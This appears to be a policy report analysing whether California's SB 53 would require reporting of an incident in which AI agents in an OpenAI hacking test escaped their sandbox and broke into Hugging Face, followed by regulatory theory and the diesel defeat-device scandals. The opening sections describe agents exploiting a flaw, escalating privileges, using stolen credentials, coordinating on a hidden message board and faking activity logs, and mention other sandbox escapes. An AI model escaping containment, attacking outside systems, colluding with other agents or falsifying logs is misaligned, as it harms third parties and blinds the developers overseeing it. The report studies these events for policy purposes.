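Hugging Face runs a popular site for sharing AI models and datasets. The attack began inside OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. The company had switched off the safety filters that normally stop the models from launching cyberattacks, because the filters would have hidden the models' real ability. KQED reports that, according to OpenAI, the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

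The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. They could reach one internal service, which fetched software packages from public sites. The models found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service, gave themselves more privileges, and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then used stolen credentials, among other methods, to break into Hugging Face.

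METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research and published its findings in late August. It found that about 1,200 agents had discovered an unsanctioned message board, where agents left messages for one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI believed that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, but METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

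Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. It detected the intrusion, stopped it, and announced it on 16 July, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, dates the escape to late July, which cannot be right if Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion.

METR's evidence is much better on what the agents did than on what OpenAI knew. Mission Local reports that the company gave investigators access to only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. These limits matter because California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident.

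The attack was one of several such incidents. The day before its announcement, OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

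### The attack under each clause

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The word "threshold" could refer to the compute threshold or to the definition of an incident. For OpenAI to owe a report, both conditions had to hold:

Report required = training compute above 10^26 AND at least one of the four kinds of incident

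The weights clause does not apply. Neither KQED nor Mission Local reports that anyone took or altered the weights of OpenAI's models, and no one was hurt.

The catastrophe clause is a closer match. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three causes in the definition. But the harm was far too small to qualify. Even a cyberattack that caused $900 million in damage and injured no one would fall short.

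The first half of the attack fits the loss-of-control clause almost exactly, since OpenAI lost control of its models, which left their environment and attacked another company. But the clause does not apply, because no one died or suffered bodily injury. Requiring bodily injury is a poor fit for cyberattacks, which can do great harm by exposing data or disabling systems.

The deception clause is the hardest to rule out, because faking activity logs looks like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring. The law's exclusion for evaluations appears only in this clause, and it covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill and had not asked the models to falsify their logs. KQED therefore overstates the exclusion when it writes that California's law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

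OpenAI could reply that it had turned off the models' safety filters and told them to hack, so some evasion of controls was part of the test. It could also argue that the attack did not show a materially higher risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The second argument seems weaker to the extent that hundreds of agents cooperated, hid what they were doing and broke into a company outside the test. The same behaviour against a hospital network or a power company could cause far more harm. But the statute does not define how much a risk must rise to count as "materially increased", and the developer has to make the first judgement about its own incident.

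The Office of Emergency Services has given only a general explanation. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to force AI companies to report all their cybersecurity incidents. This suggests that the office relied on the definition of an incident rather than compute, but it does not explain why the deception clause did not apply.

So the injury and damage wording alone excluded the attack under three of the four clauses. Under the deception clause, there is a reasonable case that OpenAI should have reported it if at least one of the models involved was above the compute threshold.

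Laws other than SB 53 could also apply. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times). A lawsuit can punish a company for harm, but the state learned of this attack because the companies chose to disclose it.

### Whether OpenAI's models were above the threshold

Neither KQED nor Mission Local gives the training compute of GPT-5.6 Sol or the unreleased model. Epoch AI estimated that training the original GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations, so a successor would need about one and a half times as much to pass 10^26. Either model could plausibly have passed that threshold, but the GPT-5 estimate is not evidence that one did.

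Other sources disagree about whether any models were above the threshold when California adopted it. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited outside analysts who thought a few models exceeded it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* states that no current model did, and that the threshold was several orders of magnitude above existing training runs. It still estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

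The two Brookings statements could both be true, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take above 10^26 operations. The claim about orders of magnitude is harder to defend, because Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 reached about two-thirds of the threshold, and Meta reported a figure for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 that was more than a third of it.

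At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met SB 53's thresholds when it passed. Mission Local takes her to mean the level of threat that requires an incident report. She may have meant compute, which would make more sense, since a company cannot meet a threshold for reporting an incident until one happens. She also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Because developers do not have to tell the state their compute totals, a legislator cannot easily find out.

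If both of OpenAI's models were below 10^26, none of the four clauses could apply, and the law would only have encouraged the company to report the attack. In that case, lowering the compute threshold would have made a report mandatory only if the deception clause covered the attack. Removing the injury requirement would have had no effect unless a model was above 10^26. The Legislature would have had to change both triggers to be sure of getting a report of an attack like this one.

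Wiener told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack because the state had several ways to trigger the bill. SB 1047 did define incidents more broadly, without requiring an injury. It would have required a report within 72 hours of an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a covered model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. But the bill covered only models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs, so it too might have excluded the models involved in the attack.

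### Claude models below 10^26

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. If so, California's compute threshold excludes most of the models that a leading AI developer released that year. Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million, so the revenue threshold does not explain the exclusion.

The statement does not include totals for individual models or Anthropic's counting method. "Most" means that one or more models could be above the threshold, possibly including the most capable ones. The totals also depend on whether the company included reinforcement learning, which California counts, or synthetic data, which the statute does not mention. A model at 3 × 10^25 would be below the threshold under any reasonable method, but one at 9 × 10^25 might not be. Without the totals, an outsider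 cannot tell whether these models were just below the threshold or far below it.

Anthropic would still be a large frontier developer if it had trained, or started to train, even one model with more than 10^26 operations. But SB 53 requires safety frameworks and incident reports only for a developer's frontier models. Anthropic could voluntarily follow the same procedures for its other models. If one of those models escaped a test and killed someone, SB 53 would not require the company to report it.

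McCandlish's statement is also relevant to whether the threshold is too high. The proportion of Claude models below it is weak evidence by itself, because some small models are cheap and limited and belong below any threshold. It matters more whether a model below 10^26 can do what OpenAI's agents did. Anthropic has disclosed unauthorised access by its own systems, and KQED describes an early version of its Mythos model breaking out of an isolated system in April 2026 after a researcher challenged it to. The compute totals of the models in those incidents would be better evidence about the threshold.

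### Requests to change the law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Constantin notes that the company had once opposed SB 53 and was the first major AI developer to call for changes. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, including conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information.

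This wording would fix much of the problem with the harm trigger. It does not require physical injury, and "could" suggests that a developer would have to act before an attack succeeded. It would plainly cover the break-in at Hugging Face. It might not cover the model that escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, since posting publicly need not compromise anyone's confidential information. Such an escape is also a warning, because it shows the developer's containment has failed.

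OpenAI asked for rules on frontier models, which SB 53 defines by compute. Unless legislators also changed that definition, an agent built on a model below 10^26 operations could break into another company without triggering the new duty. The definition may also exclude models still in training. SB 53 covers a developer as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take above 10^26, but it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than that. A model halfway through a planned run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations, for example, has used only 7.5 × 10^25.

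In November, California published a review of its AI safety laws, which its Government Operations Agency prepared with the emergency office and four outside experts. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom ordered the review after AI agents attacked governments, banks and private companies. The main recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) include more incident reporting and state-set baseline standards for all AI companies, but do not include a new figure for the compute threshold.

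If legislators took "all AI companies" literally, the 10^26 threshold would no longer determine who had to meet the baseline standards. Legislators would still need a trigger for any heavier duties on powerful models. Ziosi also treats which companies to cover as an open question in implementing SB 53, and recommends that California ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the definition of a frontier model are due by 1 January 2027.

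## What theory predicts about inputs, outcomes and management duties

California's law combines a compute threshold, a list of harms that developers must report and a duty to write safety plans. Regulators of factories, pipelines and food have used similar tools for decades, and scholars have developed theories about when each one works. How well a tool works depends largely on what the regulator can measure and what a firm gains by complying only on paper.

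### When each type of duty fits

Coglianese and Lazer argue that a regulator's choice of rule type depends on how much it costs to measure the results that matter and on how alike the firms are, meaning that they have similar operations and their technology stays fairly stable. These conditions matter because real regulators have limited budgets. A regulator that could research, monitor and enforce at no cost could succeed with any type of rule, for example by writing endlessly detailed equipment requirements and revising them whenever technology changed.

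| | Firms are alike and technology is stable | Firms differ or technology changes quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Results are cheap to measure | Outcome standard or prescriptive rule | Outcome standard |
| Results are costly to measure | Prescriptive rule | Management-based duty |

If results are easy to measure, the regulator can set a limit and leave the method to the firms, which usually know their own operations better. If results are hard to measure but firms are alike, the regulator can find one good method and require every firm to use it. Neither approach works well if results are hard to measure and firms differ. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of fruit juice, where the US Food and Drug Administration noted that no two processors used the same source of ingredients or the same technique.

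An input threshold works as well as an outcome standard when a regulator can calculate the outcome from the input. For example, burning a ton of carbon completely produces about 3.7 tons of carbon dioxide, so a regulator can use fuel records instead of a gas detector. Training compute has no such fixed relationship with danger.

Frontier AI seems to belong in the bottom right of the table. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and they use broadly similar methods, but the methods change quickly and nobody can measure catastrophic risk directly. Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum have argued for management-based AI rules on similar grounds. But parts of the problem may belong elsewhere. Security engineers already know many good ways to protect files from theft, so a prescriptive rule could cover some of what companies must do to protect model weights.

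### Telling a good plan from an empty one

Management-based duties are the main candidate when a regulator can neither measure results nor identify the best method. That is also when it is least able to tell a good plan from an empty one, because it cannot detect a bad plan from its results or compare the plan with the best method. Coglianese and Lazer add that the hazards only an insider would notice are often the easiest to leave out of a plan, and a firm has good reason to omit them if they are expensive to fix.

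Their model has two stages, in which a firm first decides whether to plan and then whether to carry out the plan. In one example, planning has a 10% chance of revealing a change that would save the firm $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a hazard that the regulator will make the firm fix for $2 million:

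Expected gain = 10% × $1 million − 10% × $2 million = −$100,000

A law that only makes firms carry out the plans they choose to write can lead to less planning, because a firm may be better off without a plan. Coglianese and Lazer think that most often neither planning nor acting on the plan is in the firm's interest, so the law has to require both.

Even then, a firm may write a poor plan. Suppose a careful risk analysis costs $2 million and a boilerplate plan costs $50,000. An inspector has a 20% chance of recognising the boilerplate and imposing a $1 million fine, the most that California's SB 53 allows for a violation. The boilerplate plan's expected cost is then $250,000, an eighth of the cost of the careful one. If the inspector were certain to recognise it, the expected cost would still be only $1.05 million. Repeated fines or damage to the firm's reputation could make careful work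 cheaper, but only if someone recognised the bad plan.

Regulators can check firms' plans more effectively, but each way of doing so has a drawback. Detailed requirements make plans easier to check but remove some of the flexibility that justified a management-based duty. If firms need approval before they start, the regulator sees every plan early, but it needs enough skilled staff to read them. Private auditors can do some of this work, though auditors whom the firms choose and pay have a reason to be lenient.

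### Means and ends in pipeline safety

In 2018 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, published a study of safety rules for high-hazard industries. The Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* separates rules about means, which require an action, from rules about ends, which require a result. It also separates "micro" rules, which target one cause of a problem, from "macro" rules, which target the whole problem. US pipeline operators are subject to rules of all four combinations.

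| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Run a low electric current through the pipe to prevent corrosion | Keep the pressure below a limit calculated from the pipe's design |
| Macro | Run a programme to find and manage the pipeline's risks | Pay for the damage if the pipeline spills |

In this framework, prescriptive rules are micro-means, management-based duties are macro-means, and outcome standards are either micro-ends or macro-ends. A limit on how often a model helps with hacking requests would be a micro-ends rule, and liability for a cyberattack would be a macro-ends rule. A developer could stay within that limit and still cause a cyberattack, for instance if its model hacks without being asked.

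Macro rules matter because disasters often have several causes. Coglianese and the other committee members draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that small failures occur constantly in complex systems and occasionally combine in ways that defeat safety devices. The Hugging Face attack fits this description, since it combined disabled safety filters, an unknown software flaw and stolen credentials. A regulator writing a separate rule for each of these would have had to anticipate all three.

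According to the National Academies' *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*, the pipeline regulator has struggled to hire people who can audit risk programmes, partly because private employers pay more. It also relies on state inspectors, many of whom are used to checklists. The agency at first let operators tailor their own programmes but has since added more specific requirements. Many small gas utilities said they lacked the engineers to run such programmes and would rather have direct instructions. This is an argument for a revenue threshold like California's, since a small developer may be less able to write a good safety plan even if its model is just as dangerous.

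The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* is sceptical of general claims that one type of rule is best. It finds that claims about the strengths and weaknesses of each type are "too often anecdotal" and that systematic research is lacking. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) notes that official US guidance makes such a general claim, calling performance standards "generally superior" to design standards because firms can choose the cheapest way to comply. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) describes the case for outcome standards as largely theoretical. The same criticism applies to management-based duties, whose effect on rare disasters is especially hard to demonstrate.

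### Limiting an input compared with limiting pollution

Economists have compared input and outcome rules most closely for pollution. Helfand (1988), in *The Effects on Production and Profits of Different Forms of Pollution Control*, models a firm with one input that increases pollution and another that reduces it. A simple version is a factory that burns x tons of coal and removes y tons of pollution from its smoke:

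Pollution = x − y

Profit in thousands of dollars = 20x − x² − y²

Without any rule, the factory burns 10 tons of coal, cleans up none of its pollution and earns $100,000. The government wants to cut pollution from 10 tons to 6, and each of the three rules below achieves this.

| Rule | Coal burned (tons) | Pollution removed (tons) | Pollution left (tons) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | 0 | 10 | $100,000 |
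| Emit at most 6 tons | 8 | 2 | 6 | $92,000 |
| Burn at most 6 tons of coal | 6 | 0 | 6 | $84,000 |
| Remove at least 4 tons | 10 | 4 | 6 | $84,000 |

The emission limit costs the factory half as much as either of the other rules, because the factory can combine burning less coal with cleaning its smoke. If it could not clean the smoke, a limit on coal and a limit on emissions would be identical. Helfand shows more generally that, for the same amount of pollution, an emission limit leaves the firm with the highest profit. Compared with an emission limit, a limit on the polluting input leads to less production, and a required amount of the cleaning input leads to more.

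The difference can be large in practice. Helfand cites a study of the steel industry by Thomas, in which directly restricting fuel use cost society about 30% of the value of steel output, while the other rules cost little more than 1%.

Helfand's firm sells in a competitive market. In 1987 the economist David Besanko compared emission limits and equipment rules in industries with only a few sellers. These sellers already tend to produce too little, and an emission limit can reduce production further, as it does in the coal example. An equipment rule may then be better for society even though it cuts pollution less efficiently.

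These models are about limits, but a compute threshold lets a developer use as much compute as it likes if it accepts the duties. Efficiency is therefore lost mainly when a firm changes its production to stay below the threshold. Suppose the factory owes a safety duty costing $5,000 if it burns more than 9 tons of coal. Cutting back from 10 tons to 9 would reduce its profit by only $1,000, so it would cut back to avoid the duty. If the threshold were 6 tons, cutting back would reduce its profit by $16,000, so it would accept the duty. Thresholds should therefore mostly change the behaviour of firms that would otherwise be just above them.

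The advantage of emission limits also depends on whether regulators can measure emissions. The USDA Economic Research Service notes that emissions are the preferred basis for standards on sources such as factory pipes, where they are easy to measure and closely tied to damage. The choice is less clear for farm runoff, which is difficult or impossible to observe. Montero (2005), in *Pollution markets with imperfectly observed emissions*, studied a regulator that could see firms' pollution-control equipment but not their emissions or output. In some cases, uniform standards led to lower emissions than tradable permits, which economists usually favour for their flexibility. Catastrophic AI risk is more like farm runoff than discharge from a factory pipe, so the usual economic argument for outcome standards is weaker for AI.

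### Liability when the harm exceeds what a firm can pay

Liability requires a firm to pay after it causes harm, but lets the firm choose how to prevent it. In a 1984 article the economist Steven Shavell set out four considerations for choosing between liability and safety regulation. Liability works well if firms know more about their risks than a regulator does, and it can be cheap to administer because courts act only after harm occurs. It works badly if a firm cannot pay for the harm or is likely to escape a lawsuit, for instance because victims cannot trace the harm to the firm.

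The limit on what a firm can pay weakens its incentive well before any disaster occurs. Suppose a precaution would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. A firm with $1 billion in assets can lose no more than that:

Yearly benefit to society = 0.5% × $10 billion = $50 million

Yearly benefit to the firm = 0.5% × $1 billion = $5 million

If the precaution costs $20 million a year, society should want it, but the firm will not pay for it. The precaution would be worth buying only if the firm had at least $4 billion to lose. Some AI developers have far more than that, but the worst AI harms could also be much larger. At $10 million per death, close to the figure US agencies use, a million deaths would amount to $10 trillion.

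The National Academies point to further weaknesses of liability. A firm may count on insurance or bankruptcy to limit what it pays, and the law caps liability for nuclear accidents and oil spills. Managers may also expect any disaster to happen after they have left. One advantage of liability is that a catastrophe is hard to hide, so the government does not need routine inspections to discover it.

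*Performance, Process, and Design Standards in Environmental Regulation* (Hueth and Melkonyan, 2003) models a firm that can cause more damage than it can pay for. A penalty for bad results has to give the firm reason both to choose a good technology and to operate it carefully. If results are cheap to measure and the necessary penalty would not bankrupt the firm, the penalty is enough. Otherwise, it may be better for the regulator to monitor how the firm operates the technology, so that the limited penalty only has to influence which technology the firm chooses. A government could similarly combine liability for AI disasters with inspections of a developer's daily safety work.

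### Effort moves to what the rule measures

A regulator that measures only part of a firm's safety work may get more of that part and less of the rest. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard economic account of this problem in 1991. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and a strong reward for the task the employer can measure draws effort away from the others. If the other tasks matter enough, a weak reward, or none at all, can work better.

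An AI developer might have ten safety researchers, five who train its model to refuse dangerous requests and five who look for unknown ways the model could fail. If a law sets a strict limit on dangerous answers, the developer may move three researchers from the second group to the first. Its test results will improve, but the public could be less safe. The developer could solve this problem by hiring more people, but it has little reason to if it wants to pass the test as cheaply as possible.

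Regulators can add to the problem by choosing measures because they are convenient, which the National Academies call the streetlight effect. A good measure can also leave out something important. For example, testing only whether children can open a package may lead to packages that many adults cannot open either. Firms can also cheat, as some diesel engine makers did by building engines that recognised the official emissions test and ran differently during it. Regulators can look for such cheating by monitoring results that do not count towards compliance.

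Triggers distort effort in the same way. A study cited by the National Academies found that some small firms stored hazardous chemicals off-site to stay below the quantity at which safety rules applied. Some of the chemicals ended up in unsafe conditions, which increased the danger. A developer could likewise stay below a compute threshold without reducing the danger, by obtaining the same capability through methods that don't count toward the threshold.

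### How long a safe record has to be

An outcome standard based on disasters needs a great deal of experience before it says much about rare ones. Let p be the chance that one system causes a disaster in a year, and let n be the number of system-years, so that ten systems running for five years make 50. If the risk is constant and the years are independent, the chance of seeing no disaster is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the true risk is below p, a regulator needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

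(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. For a risk of one in a thousand, the regulator needs about 3,000 system-years without a disaster. Twenty frontier AI systems would take 150 years to accumulate them. For a risk of one in 10,000, they would take 1,500 years.

In practice the problem is worse, because developers replace their models often and a new model may be more dangerous than the last. Systems that share a flaw or a supplier are also not independent, so twenty of them provide less evidence than the calculation assumes.

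It is even harder to learn whether a law is working. Suppose a law halves each system's annual risk of a disaster from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. Over 3,000 system-years, a regulator should expect three disasters without the law and one or two with it. Two disasters would be unsurprising either way. Coglianese and the rest of the National Academies committee warn that a long period without a disaster may persuade a regulator that its rules are controlling the risk when they are not.

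The committee suggests that regulators and firms collect data on near misses, which are more common than disasters. If there were 100 serious near misses for every disaster, a disaster risk of one in 1,000 per system-year would mean about one near miss every ten system-years. Thirty system-years without any would then be good evidence that the risk was lower. But nobody knows the ratio for AI, and the committee cautions that near misses may not track major accidents closely enough to support enforceable limits. Regulators can still use near misses to decide where to look, which is a reason to collect reports of AI escapes that injure no one. California's loss-of-control clause doesn't cover such escapes.

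### Setting a threshold when misses cost more than false alarms

A legislator choosing a compute threshold has to decide how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to regulate a harmless one. The following example uses 12 hypothetical models, four of them dangerous.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Dangerous models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 | 2 | 1 |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 1 | 2 |
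| 10^24 to 10^25 | 1 | 5 |

A threshold of 10^26 misses two dangerous models and raises one false alarm. Lowering it to 10^25 leaves one miss and three false alarms, and at 10^24 there are no misses but eight false alarms. If a false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs r units, the total cost of each threshold is:

| Threshold (FLOP) | Total cost | If r = 1 | If r = 3 | If r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
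| 10^26 | 2r + 1 | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 10^25 | r + 3 | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| 10^24 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The highest threshold is best when a miss is less than twice as bad as a false alarm. The middle one is best when a miss is two to five times as bad, and the lowest is best when it is more than five times as bad. Two legislators who agree about every model could therefore still want thresholds that differ by a factor of 100, because they weigh misses against false alarms differently.

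Missing a dangerous model does not make a disaster certain, so the cost of a miss is the damage multiplied by how much the duty would have reduced the probability of disaster. A possible catastrophe therefore does not always justify the lowest threshold. Suppose complying with the duty costs $2 million per model and the disaster would cost $10 billion. If the duty reduces the chance of disaster by 0.02 percentage points, a miss costs $2 million, r is 1 and the best threshold is 10^26. If the reduction is 0.2 percentage points, a miss costs $20 million, r is 10 and the best threshold is 10^24.

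Accident records cannot settle which of these reductions is right. A regulator would need about 1,500 system-years without a disaster just to establish that a model's yearly risk was below 0.2%. Legislators therefore have to rely on judgement for the most important number in the calculation. A better metric would make them less dependent on that judgement. For example, a capability test that caught all four dangerous models and only one harmless one would cost 1 unit whatever the value of r.

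### Predictions for older industries

Pollution control, process safety and food safety offer decades of evidence against which to check these theories. They predict that:

- Firms that know how a regulator will test their products will do better in the test than in ordinary use, especially if real compliance is expensive. Similar results in both settings would count against this.
- A duty to plan without a duty to act will lead firms to make changes that save them money, and progress will slow as they run out of such changes. The theory would be wrong if firms kept making costly improvements voluntarily.
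- Some firms just above a quantity threshold will move below it, and the threshold will miss hazards that depend on something other than quantity.
- Management-based duties will work better where the regulator has enough skilled staff to challenge firms' plans. If poorly staffed regulators do just as well, empty plans are a smaller problem than Coglianese and Lazer suggest.
- Adding a measured limit to a planning duty will improve the result that the regulator measures more than it improves other aspects of safety.

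## Diesel emissions tests and engines built to pass them

Diesel engines offer a good check on the prediction that firms will do better in a test they know than in ordinary use. American regulators had a numerical limit on exhaust gases, instruments to measure them and a standard laboratory test. Truck engine makers in the 1990s, and Volkswagen from the 2009 model year, still sold engines that met the limit in the laboratory but exceeded it on the road.

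### How software recognised the test

Volkswagen's cars could emit no more than 0.07 grams per mile of nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that help form smog and can cause asthma attacks and early death. Before a car model goes on sale, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must certify that it meets the limit in a test on a dynamometer, a treadmill for cars. The car follows a fixed sequence of speeds, called a driving cycle, while instruments measure the exhaust. The main cycle for cars lasts 31 minutes and covers 11 miles. Truck engines had a separate 20-minute test.

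The test cycle is public so that independent laboratories can repeat it, but this also lets a manufacturer program an engine to recognise it. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li et al.) reconstructs Volkswagen's method from the engine software and from technical documents that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online.

When the engine started, the software normally treated the drive as a test and kept the emission controls on. It then compared the distance the car had travelled with the distance it should have covered by that moment in each of several known test cycles. For example, a car on a highway at 65 miles per hour covers almost 11 miles in ten minutes, a distance that takes half an hour in the main cycle. Once the distance no longer matched any stored cycle, the software relaxed the controls. Four versions from December 2014, when California officials were already investigating the company,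 also checked whether the driver had turned the steering wheel by more than 20 degrees.

Under this design, Volkswagen lost little if the software misclassified an ordinary drive as a test, because the car merely ran cleaner than the company wanted. The legal term for such a mechanism is "defeat device". Contag and colleagues searched 926 versions of the software and found a potential defeat device in 406 of them. They also found a simpler, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X.

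Volkswagen had an engineering reason to cheat. Feeding exhaust back into the engine reduces NOx but produces more soot, and the soot wears out the filter that traps it. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, which Contag and colleagues cite, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles, but Volkswagen had to make it last 120,000.

### The truck-engine settlements of 1998

In October 1998, seven manufacturers with 95% of the US market for heavy diesel engines settled charges that they had installed defeat devices. According to the Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998), they had sold an estimated 1.3 million of these engines. The engines passed the 20-minute emissions test but emitted up to three times the NOx limit on the highway.

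In 1998 alone, the engines emitted more than 1.3 million tons of excess NOx, about a ton per engine. The excess was 6% of all NOx from American cars, trucks and industry. Coglianese and Nash write in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the excess emissions may have contributed to more than 4,100 premature deaths.

The EPA discovered the problem in 1997 by testing one company's engine. The seven companies agreed to pay $83.4 million in civil penalties. This was a record for an environmental case at the time, but it came to only about $64 per engine. The companies also had to spend more than $850 million on measures such as cleaner engines and recalls, and to pass extra tests designed to detect new defeat devices.

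Transport Topics' *'EPA Betrayed Us'* reported that the manufacturers denied polluting illegally and said the EPA had known what they were doing. The Independent Institute, an American think tank, took their side, arguing that the EPA had approved the electronic controls and that the engines met the agency's standards precisely on the agency's own tests.

This objection has some force because a firm that passes the official test can reasonably say it has done what the regulator asked. But the Clean Air Act also bans defeat devices, which let an engine pass the test and pollute outside it. The ban has exceptions, such as for devices that protect the engine from damage, so a manufacturer can often dispute whether it applies. The companies settled, so no court decided whether they had violated the ban.

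The settlements did not end the practice. Cummins, one of the seven, later agreed to pay $1.675 billion over defeat devices in some of its engines. Local News Matters reported that this was the largest civil penalty under the Clean Air Act.

### The road tests that exposed Volkswagen

The research that exposed Volkswagen began as an effort to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could have low NOx emissions, not as a search for fraud. American diesels seemed to be good examples, so the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group, paid West Virginia University about $69,000 to test three of them, according to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*, a presentation by the testers, Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

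In 2013 the researchers fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on five routes in California. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, and tested two on a dynamometer. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* without naming the cars, which the later presentation identified.

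| Car | NOx in the laboratory, as a share of the limit | NOx on the road, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | About 50% | 15 to 35 |
| Volkswagen Passat | About 36% | 5 to 20 |
| BMW | Not tested | At or below 1, but about 10 on a hilly route |

The laboratory tests showed that the two Volkswagens could meet the limit, so broken equipment was an unlikely explanation. But the Passat also stayed below the limit on flat highway at a steady speed, so a short road test there would have missed the problem. Thompson and colleagues warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars.

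After the university's report came out in May 2014, regulators needed another 16 months to establish the cause. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December. On 3 September 2015 its engineers admitted using a defeat device, and the EPA issued its first notice of violation two weeks later. That notice covered about 482,000 cars, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

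The total rose to about 590,000 once the EPA added models with larger engines. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports NOx emissions of up to 40 times the standard for 2.0-litre cars and up to nine times for 3.0-litre cars. At 40 times the standard, a car emits 2.8 grams of NOx per mile. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, by Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, reports that American cars emitted about 3.4 grams per mile before the government regulated them, and puts Volkswagen's payments at $22 billion, or about $37,000 per car.

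### Complying with the test instead of its purpose

Coglianese and Nash studied the truck-engine case in *The Law of the Test* (2017). They argue that an outcome standard in practice requires firms to pass a test, and that firms free to choose their methods can find ones that pass the test but defeat its purpose. Truck buyers wanted fuel economy and responsive engines, both of which they could notice, but had little reason to care about NOx emissions. A manufacturer could satisfy both its customers and the EPA by making the engine run differently during the test than on the road.

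Firms can also pass a test without cheating and still not achieve its purpose. *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, The Regulatory Review, 2015) gives the example of early American air bags. The test used crash dummies the size of an average man, so manufacturers designed air bags to inflate with enough force to protect a man of that size. The bags protected many people but killed children and small adults in otherwise minor accidents. Regulators later added dummies of other sizes.

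The European diesel case fell somewhere between fraud and an incomplete test. After the Volkswagen scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, by more than sixfold on average, according to the University of Michigan. The manufacturers did not hide their devices, claiming that legal exemptions covered them.

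Coglianese and Nash do not want regulators to abandon outcome standards, and a prescriptive rule probably would not have stopped Volkswagen. Both of its cars in the West Virginia study had modern equipment for removing NOx, so an inspector checking for that equipment would have found it, even though the software reduced its effect on the road. The rule would also have had to cover how the software operated the equipment.

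### Why emissions fell anyway

Vehicle emissions have nonetheless fallen under the same kind of standard. Jacobsen and colleagues found that new American vehicles in 2020 emitted 99.5% less NOx per mile than vehicles did before regulation. They compared California with the rest of the country, and cars with light trucks, because the limits for each changed at different times. They estimate that the standards caused between 50% and 100% of the decline in emission rates.

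The 99.5% figure comes from certification tests, the type of test Volkswagen cheated on. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore also examined 65 million records from used vehicles. Some came from roadside sensors that shine infrared or ultraviolet beams through the exhaust of passing traffic. A defeat device should not be able to recognise that it is being tested this way. The sensors are inaccurate for individual vehicles, so the researchers used them more to confirm that emissions had fallen than to measure by how much. Most of the evidence concerns petrol vehicles, so it does not show that diesel standards worked equally well.

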